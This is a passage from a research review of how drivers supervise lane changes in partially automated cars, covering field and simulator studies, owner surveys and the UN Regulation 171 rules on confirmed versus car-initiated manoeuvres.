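Super Cruise attempted 698 lane changes in the study. It started 510 (about 43 per driver), and drivers commanded the other 188 (about 16 each). Drivers looked in a mirror or over their shoulder during nearly all completed lane changes, whether Super Cruise or the driver was steering. The number and duration of these glances did not differ significantly between Super Cruise and manual lane changes, and drivers kept checking as they gained experience. The researchers conclude that drivers stayed vigilant both when they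 commanded the change and when the car started it.

The result counts against the idea that drivers need to approve or request a lane change before they will look. But the significance tests compare Super Cruise with manual driving, so they do not show whether drivers look equally carefully, or at the same moment, in commanded and automatic changes. The timing matters because a driver who looks before commanding a change can still prevent it, rather than having to cancel it after the car has begun to move. Super Cruise did not prompt drivers for confirmation in either type of change.

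With 12 drivers, the study can show that this kind of checking is common among new users, but not how many drivers eventually stop. Even if all 12 had kept checking throughout, up to about 22 per cent of drivers in general might stop within ten days, at 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the 12 were a random sample, which volunteers rarely are.

The large number of lane changes does not solve the problem, because lane changes by the same driver resemble each other. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with the formula

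*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of lane changes, *m* is the average number per driver and *r* is the correlation between lane changes by the same driver. Here *n* is 698 and *m* is about 58. The study's value of *r* is unknown, but if it were 0.2, the 698 lane changes would carry about as much information as 56 by 56 different people.

With only 12 drivers, a lack of significant differences is weak evidence that checking did not change. If the researchers had compared each driver's average number of glances with and without Super Cruise, they would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.9 times its standard deviation between drivers. They could easily have missed a modest decline in checking.

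By contrast, Noonan and colleagues found that Tesla drivers checked less both before and during lane changes when the car did the steering. Their larger dataset may have revealed an effect that the Super Cruise study was too small to detect. The systems also differ, and Super Cruise may cancel a lane change if it classifies the driver as inattentive.

Drivers skipped the mirror more often in the simulator study by Muslim and colleagues than in the study by Llaneras and colleagues. However, people have a stronger reason to look in real traffic, and Llaneras and colleagues counted a glance in any mirror or over the shoulder as a check.

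Drivers may also watch lane changes closely because they do not yet trust the car to make them. According to the Department for Transport review, drivers in one field study trusted lane-change assistance less than adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Since trust generally grows with use, checking that depends on distrust might fade after months of good lane changes. Llaneras and colleagues recommend longer studies.

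### Five days of takeovers

Drivers can become less attentive even as their skill improves. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had 49 people drive the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. Each trip lasted about 30 minutes, including roughly 20 on a dual carriageway where the car could drive itself at Level 3. Participants brought whatever they would want to use in such a car, and most spent the time on their phones.

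On the first day, drivers looked at the road for about a third of the automated drive. By the fifth day, this had fallen below 20 per cent. The car was at Level 3, so they were allowed to look away, but the trend suggests that people quickly start using the freedom automation gives them.

At the end of the dual carriageway, the car gave a 60-second warning and then a ten-second request to resume control. After taking over on day one, participants drifted an average of more than two metres to the left and had not returned to their lane after ten seconds. On days two and three, they took about eight seconds to return to it. By days four and five, the average driver stayed within the lane, although half a metre or more off centre.

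On day four, bad weather forced an emergency takeover with an urgent alarm and only ten seconds' notice. Drivers steered most accurately that day, which Large and colleagues attribute to heightened alertness. Their trust did not fall afterwards, and their acceptance of the technology was highest on day five. Drivers who handle an emergency successfully may learn that they can cope rather than that they should watch the road.

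The improvement in steering is encouraging for designs that regularly return some control to the driver. However, participants may have improved partly because they got used to a simulator with a gaming steering wheel. This can't be ruled out without a comparison group that drove manually all week. Participants also practised the same takeover at the same place on most days, whereas a real failure could happen anywhere.

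Large and colleagues also tested displays that might keep drivers involved. In the emergency, participants who had a continuous display of the health of the car's sensors got their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than those without it, but they did not check their mirrors more. Other participants received advice to check for hazards before taking over. About 36 per cent of them checked both side mirrors, while almost nobody did so after a plain instruction to resume control. Most drivers therefore ignored the advice, even with an alarm sounding, and drivers could also ignore a car that asks them to check before confirming a manoeuvre.

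### How far Level 2 research applies to newer systems

The reviewers for the Department for Transport set out to learn whether drivers' understanding and behaviour depend on whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre. They report no study that compared the two cases, and their bibliography omits the Super Cruise study. This is a serious gap in a review that the government commissioned to inform policy on DCAS, the newer Level 2 systems that can perform manoeuvres.

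In the closest evidence they cite, Cramer and Klohr had a car on a test track tilt slightly to signal that it was about to change lane. Participants found this useful, and a two-second announcement suited them, which left about four seconds in total before the lane change. The experiment tested whether people noticed and liked the signal, not whether they would use those four seconds to stop an unsafe manoeuvre.

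The reviewers found that drivers were generally less attentive and less aware of the situation when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. The evidence on mental workload was mixed, with most studies finding little or no difference. Much of the research used small groups and short drives, and only one of the 59 studies took place in the UK.

The reviewers warn policymakers not to rely too heavily on this research when considering DCAS and system-initiated manoeuvres. Most drivers in these studies never had to supervise a car that decides on a manoeuvre and starts it. Drivers already struggle to tell which mode the car is in, and with such a car they would also have to work out what it is about to do and why.

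Some findings from older systems probably apply to newer ones better than others. If drivers become less attentive when a car only holds its lane, they have no obvious reason to become more attentive when it also chooses when to overtake. Drivers who command a lane change themselves may check their mirrors well, but this is a less reliable guide to how they will behave when the car chooses, because they have already decided to move and know when to look. The reviewers recommend following drivers of the newer systems on real roads over time, and using test tracks for situations too dangerous to create in traffic.

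### What owners believe and say they would do

In the IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024, *Design intent gets lost in translation*) also tested whether owners knew how their own lane centring responded when they steered. They showed each owner a video of a driver moving from one side of the lane to the other and asked how the owner's own car would respond. In all four groups, most owners thought the system would stay on, but at the time only the Ford and Nissan systems did.

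| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| System allows extended hands-free driving on some roads | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or more hands-free | 45% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
| Owners who said they drove hands-free most or all of the time | 30% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Owners who would have no hands on the wheel beside a swerving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

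Owners' beliefs about hands-free driving also bore little relation to how their systems were designed. More Tesla owners than GM owners thought they could let go of the wheel for 30 seconds or longer, although only the GM system permitted it. Owners of all four makes had used their systems regularly for a year or more on average, so experience had not corrected these mistakes. A carmaker therefore can't assume that drivers will learn from daily use what a confirmation means or which checks they must still make themselves.

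What owners said they would do nevertheless varied with the steering design. Mueller and colleagues showed them videos of an empty road, a pickup with a trailer running close to the lane line, and the same pickup swerving in and out of its lane. Ford and Nissan owners were more inclined than Tesla and GM owners to hold the wheel when the pickup was present, but the groups hardly differed on the empty road. Most people in every group said they would hold the wheel in the swerving scene, though about one in ten Tesla or GM owners would have had no hands on it, compared with one in 20 Ford or Nissan owners.

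Depending on the video, Ford and Nissan owners were also 26 to 36 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane. Since most owners misunderstood how their systems worked, any influence of the design probably came through habit rather than knowledge. Drivers who can make small corrections without the automation switching off may get used to making them. The researchers adjusted for how often owners drove hands-free and how they would steer without the system, which reduces but does not remove the bias from owners having chosen their own cars.

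Stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, because people may give the answer that makes them look responsible or may not know what they would do. Nordhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, asked drivers how often they monitored the road. In manual driving, 79 per cent said they always did, which few people can manage. With partial automation, 62 per cent said so. The drop is more informative than either figure, because drivers who exaggerate probably do so in both answers.

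Drivers' behaviour can also change when what they report does not. After the staged failure in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, drivers watched the road and held the wheel more, but their trust ratings did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

A survey like this also doesn't measure whether drivers would notice a hazard in time. The owners watched a video in which a swerving trailer was the main event, and they could take as long as they liked to answer. They had no phone in their hand and had not just had a long run of uneventful drives. On the road, a driver has to notice the trailer first, and someone who sincerely intends to hold the wheel beside it may still be reading a message when it appears. In the crashes that the NTSB investigated, the drivers did not notice the hazard, or did not react to it, in time.

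## Rules on who may start a manoeuvre

The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for every lane change, even one that the car starts on its own. Countries differ on whether carmakers may sell cars that do this. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan, two United Nations regulations set the rules, and until 2025 they allowed automated lane changes only if the driver commanded or confirmed them. Governments have since begun to let the car start them itself.

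### Lane changes on command

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, governments added rules in 2018 for category C lane changes, which the driver starts and the car carries out. The driver first switches the function on, then starts each lane change with an input such as the indicator. At first, drivers had to switch the function on again whenever they reached a road where the rules permitted it. A proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would let them switch it on in advance, because having to switch it on again was confusing and put most drivers off using it.

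The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, raised a different problem in a 2018 letter to the European Commission, *Safety concerns re: updates to UN Regulation 79*. A category C car only had to check the traffic behind. The driver was expected to check ahead and to the side, but might think the car had already done so.

ETSC also objected to category D, a planned type of system that would propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. Such a car would check in every direction, so drivers could mistake it for an automated car and not realise that they still had to verify its proposals. ETSC asked the Commission and EU governments not to regulate or approve category D.

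The letter contained no direct evidence on confirmed lane changes. The fatal Tesla crash it cited happened before the company's cars could propose lane changes. The later simulator study by Muslim and colleagues gives the concern some support, since almost a third of the drivers who approved a lane change had not checked the mirror.

### What counts as consent

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate vehicle regulations, set separate rules for manoeuvres that the driver confirms in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024. Carmakers can still have a lane-change function approved under Regulation 79, as long as they do not declare it part of a driver control assistance system (DCAS).

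Regulation 171 defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. This includes lane changes, turns, roundabouts and steering round a parked van. The rules on confirmation therefore do not cover driving straight on at a green light.

| Original text of Regulation 171 | Driver-commanded | Proposed and confirmed | System-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
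| What must happen first | The driver commands it, without a request from the car | The driver acknowledges the car's proposal | The driver receives enough notice to react |
| Timing of the message | No advance proposal | Early enough for the driver to answer | At least 3 seconds ahead, where possible |
| If the driver does nothing | The car does not start | The car does not start | The car goes ahead |
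| Traffic rules | The driver has to ensure compliance | The car aims not to propose a violation | The carmaker designs the car to comply |
| Approval in 2024 | Possible | Possible | Not yet possible |

The rules for confirmed manoeuvres do not prescribe how the driver must confirm. BMW obtained approval for the iX3, which accepts a glance in the mirror as confirmation. The rules also set no minimum time for the driver to respond. The driver must have "sufficient time", and the carmaker must explain its timing to the authority that approves the car.

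After the driver confirms, the car must still check that the target lane is clear, that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and that it can drive stably in the new lane. These checks cover the case where the gap closes while the driver is looking, but they rely on the same sensors that found the gap.

A confirmed lane change must also leave more room than a commanded one. In a commanded change, the car may make an approaching driver brake at up to 3 m/s². In a confirmed change, which the car proposes, it must aim not to make that driver slow down unless traffic requires it.

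The car also has to allow for a vehicle approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors. The regulation sets that vehicle's assumed speed at the speed limit for a commanded change and 10 per cent above the limit for a confirmed one, with a maximum of 130 km/h in both cases. If the car is doing 90 km/h where the limit is 110, the regulation's minimum gap, calculated with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, requires the sensors to cover about 32 metres behind the car for a commanded change and 41 metres for a confirmed one. Where the limit is 130 km/h, the two distances are the same.

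### Hands, eyes and brakes

The car may not start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. This should block approval by a driver who is looking at a phone, provided the camera can detect this, which it could not in the Philadelphia crash.

Carmakers specify which areas matter for the driving task at a given moment, and a driver looking at any one of them counts as visually engaged, so the rule does not require the driver to check the mirror. The instrument panel never counts as one of these areas. A driver reading a proposal there is looking away, by the regulation's definition, and has to look up before the car may start the manoeuvre.

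That look must last at least 200 milliseconds, the same length of glance that restarted the timer in the San Antonio crash. The regulation also requires the look to be long enough for the situation, and it requires a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away. A well-designed strategy might have detected the San Antonio driver's inattention.

If the driver keeps looking away at speeds above 10 km/h, the car must give a warning within five seconds, a stronger one within eight and an instruction to take over within 13. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 18 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car can travel about 150 metres before the first warning is due. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024), Frank Mütze of ETSC describes five seconds as two and a half times what is considered safe.

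Under the original text, a driver had to receive a request to hold the wheel within five seconds of letting go, or within ten if the camera confirmed that they were watching the road. Hands-free driving therefore needed special permission, which the EU gave to Ford and BMW in 2024, according to Mütze.

The rules on braking conflict with a design that looked promising in the Ulm experiment, where drivers braked more often when braking left the automation on. Under the original text, once the driver has braked harder than the car, the car may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. Small steering corrections are allowed without this restriction.

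### How the rules changed

The original text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of their requirements blank. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments later voted 41 to 0 to remove these references because they wanted to reduce the risk that people would misinterpret the regulation. They permitted such manoeuvres in two later sets of amendments.

| Version | Status | Manoeuvres the car may start itself, outside emergencies |
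|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since 22 September 2024 | None |
| 01 series of amendments | In force since 26 September 2025 | Lane changes on motorways, with the driver's hands on the wheel |
| 02 series of amendments | Adopted in June 2026 | Manoeuvres on motorways with hands off the wheel, and on other roads with hands on |

The UN working party on automated vehicles took the first step in January 2025, when it accepted both hands-free driving and system-initiated lane changes on motorways, but not in combination, according to ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025). Representatives of the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the UK questioned the safety of both features and wanted more data before discussing the combination. The Spanish edition of the regulation, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), gives the date these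 amendments took effect.

A year later, the working party endorsed the combination for motorways. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reported that the new rules would also let cars start manoeuvres on all other roads, including city streets, if the driver's hands were on the wheel. The proposal summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) agrees.

The session report on the same page records two objections. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the extensions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again.

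GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the committee of governments that votes on UN regulations adopted the 02 series in June 2026, but gives no date for its entry into force. A United Nations (2025) notice on earlier amendments to Regulation 171 refers to a six-month period after governments are notified. If the same period applies, the new rules cannot take effect before December 2026, and until then the car may start lane changes only on motorways and only with the driver's hands on the wheel.

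In May 2026 the working party sent a further amendment to a vote planned for November. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These roads would have at least two lanes, a barrier or other physical separation between directions of traffic, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, and no intersections or crossings at road level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway's expert asked what safety benefit the concept would bring.

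### The case for letting the car start

The official reasons for the change concern new functions more than safety. In reply to China's question, the chair of the group that drafted the amendments said that each series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in earlier versions. The chair of the working party added that its regulations should improve safety, and invited governments to send data.

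UNECE gives a further justification in the introduction to Regulation 171. It accepts that a car may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation for this. It also warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may supervise it less closely. The driver's involvement is therefore likely to compensate less well as the system improves.

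The parts suppliers' association (CLEPA) and the carmakers' association (OICA) submitted a paper on risk management to a UN workshop in September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* also lists a paper on lane-change procedure and reaction time that the two associations produced with Germany and the European Commission.

Mütze, who opposes system-initiated manoeuvres, reports the industry's case second-hand. He says industry representatives claimed benefits over manual driving, using lane changes as their example, but provided no scientific evidence. They also argued that driver monitoring would warn people who treated an assisted car as a self-driving one. Mütze replies that monitoring can establish where a driver is looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. He also cites recent research that found no difference in workload between assisted and manual driving, although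 assisted driving is often claimed to reduce it. This agrees with most studies in the UK evidence review.

Tesla also published no crash rates to support its 2019 claim that safety was comparable without driver confirmation. Independent studies provide better support. In a study by Llaneras and colleagues, Super Cruise drivers usually checked their surroundings even when the car started the lane change. Muslim and colleagues found that asking drivers for approval did not make them more likely to look in the mirror.

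Both studies covered overtaking and lane changes on large roads, while the 2026 amendments also cover city streets. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) argues that at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, drivers have little or no chance to override the car unless they react very quickly with a foot already on the brake. Every driver in the Ulm experiment intervened when the car failed to give way to another vehicle, but the experimenters had told them to be ready.

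The short warning is another weakness. The original text specifies three seconds, but participants in the study by Muslim and colleagues considered even six seconds too short for deciding whether to cancel. Those participants were using a Level 3 car and had no duty to watch the road, so a Level 2 driver should be more aware of the traffic when the warning starts, unless their attention has drifted.

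### The case for keeping consent

ETSC's argument about liability, which does not depend on experiments, is that if the car chooses the wrong moment to overtake, the driver is liable for a decision made by someone else's software. Mütze considers this unfair, particularly because driving lessons do not teach people to supervise automation and people are poor at doing it for long periods.

Asking for confirmation reduces this unfairness but does not remove it. A driver who presses a button has agreed to the manoeuvre, but partly because the car offered it, and without being able to see how thoroughly its software checked the gap. ETSC raised a similar difficulty in 2018, when it opposed confirmed lane changes as well. It has fairly consistently wanted a clear line between cars that assist and cars that take responsibility, and confirmation does not provide one.

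The safety evidence that Mütze cites is less specific than his conclusion. In the Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes, the car did not propose a manoeuvre that the driver could have refused. Dunn's and Reagan's studies of distraction did not compare manoeuvres started by the car with those started by the driver. Insurance data from the United States show little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, but these data also concern the systems as a whole.

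Mütze also discusses a study that found, by contrast, that Tesla drivers did not trust Autopilot too much. It suggested that Autopilot's frequent mistakes kept them attentive. The paper seems to have disappeared from official channels, so it provides only limited evidence. Its finding fits Endsley's automation conundrum, and Mütze points out that no regulator could require a car to fail regularly to keep its driver alert.

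He proposes developing Level 3 cars instead, in which the driver is not responsible while the car drives itself. He argues that they would bring the same benefits as assisted driving without the side effects. This is too optimistic, because Level 3 cars would settle who is responsible during automated driving but would not solve the problem of takeovers.

Motoring organisations share some of these worries. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA stresses that drivers must understand the difference between systems that help them drive and systems that drive for them, and warns against underestimating the demands of supervision.

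Reports from cars in use could help settle the dispute, but the original text of Regulation 171 requires few of the relevant numbers. Carmakers must notify the approval authority of serious crashes they learn about if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it. The United States uses a 30-second window. Carmakers must also report each year the distance driven with the system, its failures and the number of unresponsive drivers, among other figures. They do not have to report how many proposals drivers accepted, refused or ignored. A 2026 amendment described by GlobalAutoRegs deals with tracking system-initiated manoeuvres, which may make comparisons easier.

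### American ratings and other national rules

IIHS has no regulatory power but rates the safeguards in partially automated cars. Its researchers reviewed dozens of studies for *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), which recommends that such cars not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input.

The researchers doubted that a small input would be enough. They warned that drivers are more likely to lose track of the traffic when their part in a lane change is only "the flick of a lever", and that they might start the change without checking that the next lane is empty. The advice therefore includes shared steering and several methods of monitoring the driver. IIHS cautions that adopting only some of its recommendations could make a car more dangerous.

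The IIHS ratings published in 2024 require the driver to start or confirm every lane change. According to Mütze, none of the first 14 systems was rated "good", one was "acceptable", two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". The ratings also cover driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures, so a poor rating does not necessarily mean that a system changed lanes without the driver's confirmation.

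In explaining the lane-change requirement to ETSC, IIHS acknowledged that researchers still disagree about whether manoeuvres started by the car carry a crash risk, and that nobody knows which safeguards would keep the driver sufficiently involved. It thinks carmakers should have to prove that the feature is safe. The requirement is therefore a precaution, and the ratings are not evidence that confirmation prevents crashes.

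The US federal government places no comparable condition on sales. The UN rules on assisted driving do not apply there, and Tesla and GM already sell cars that start lane changes themselves. Federal agencies mainly act after a car is on the road, by collecting crash reports, investigating and ordering recalls if necessary. ETSC wants the EU to set up an agency with similar powers, because Europe has no central body that investigates crashes involving these systems.

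In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that China was developing its own national standard and following the changes to Regulation 171. In May, China's expert rejected the "highway-like road" concept as incompatible with the country's road classification. The session reports do not indicate whether the Chinese standard will require drivers to confirm manoeuvres.
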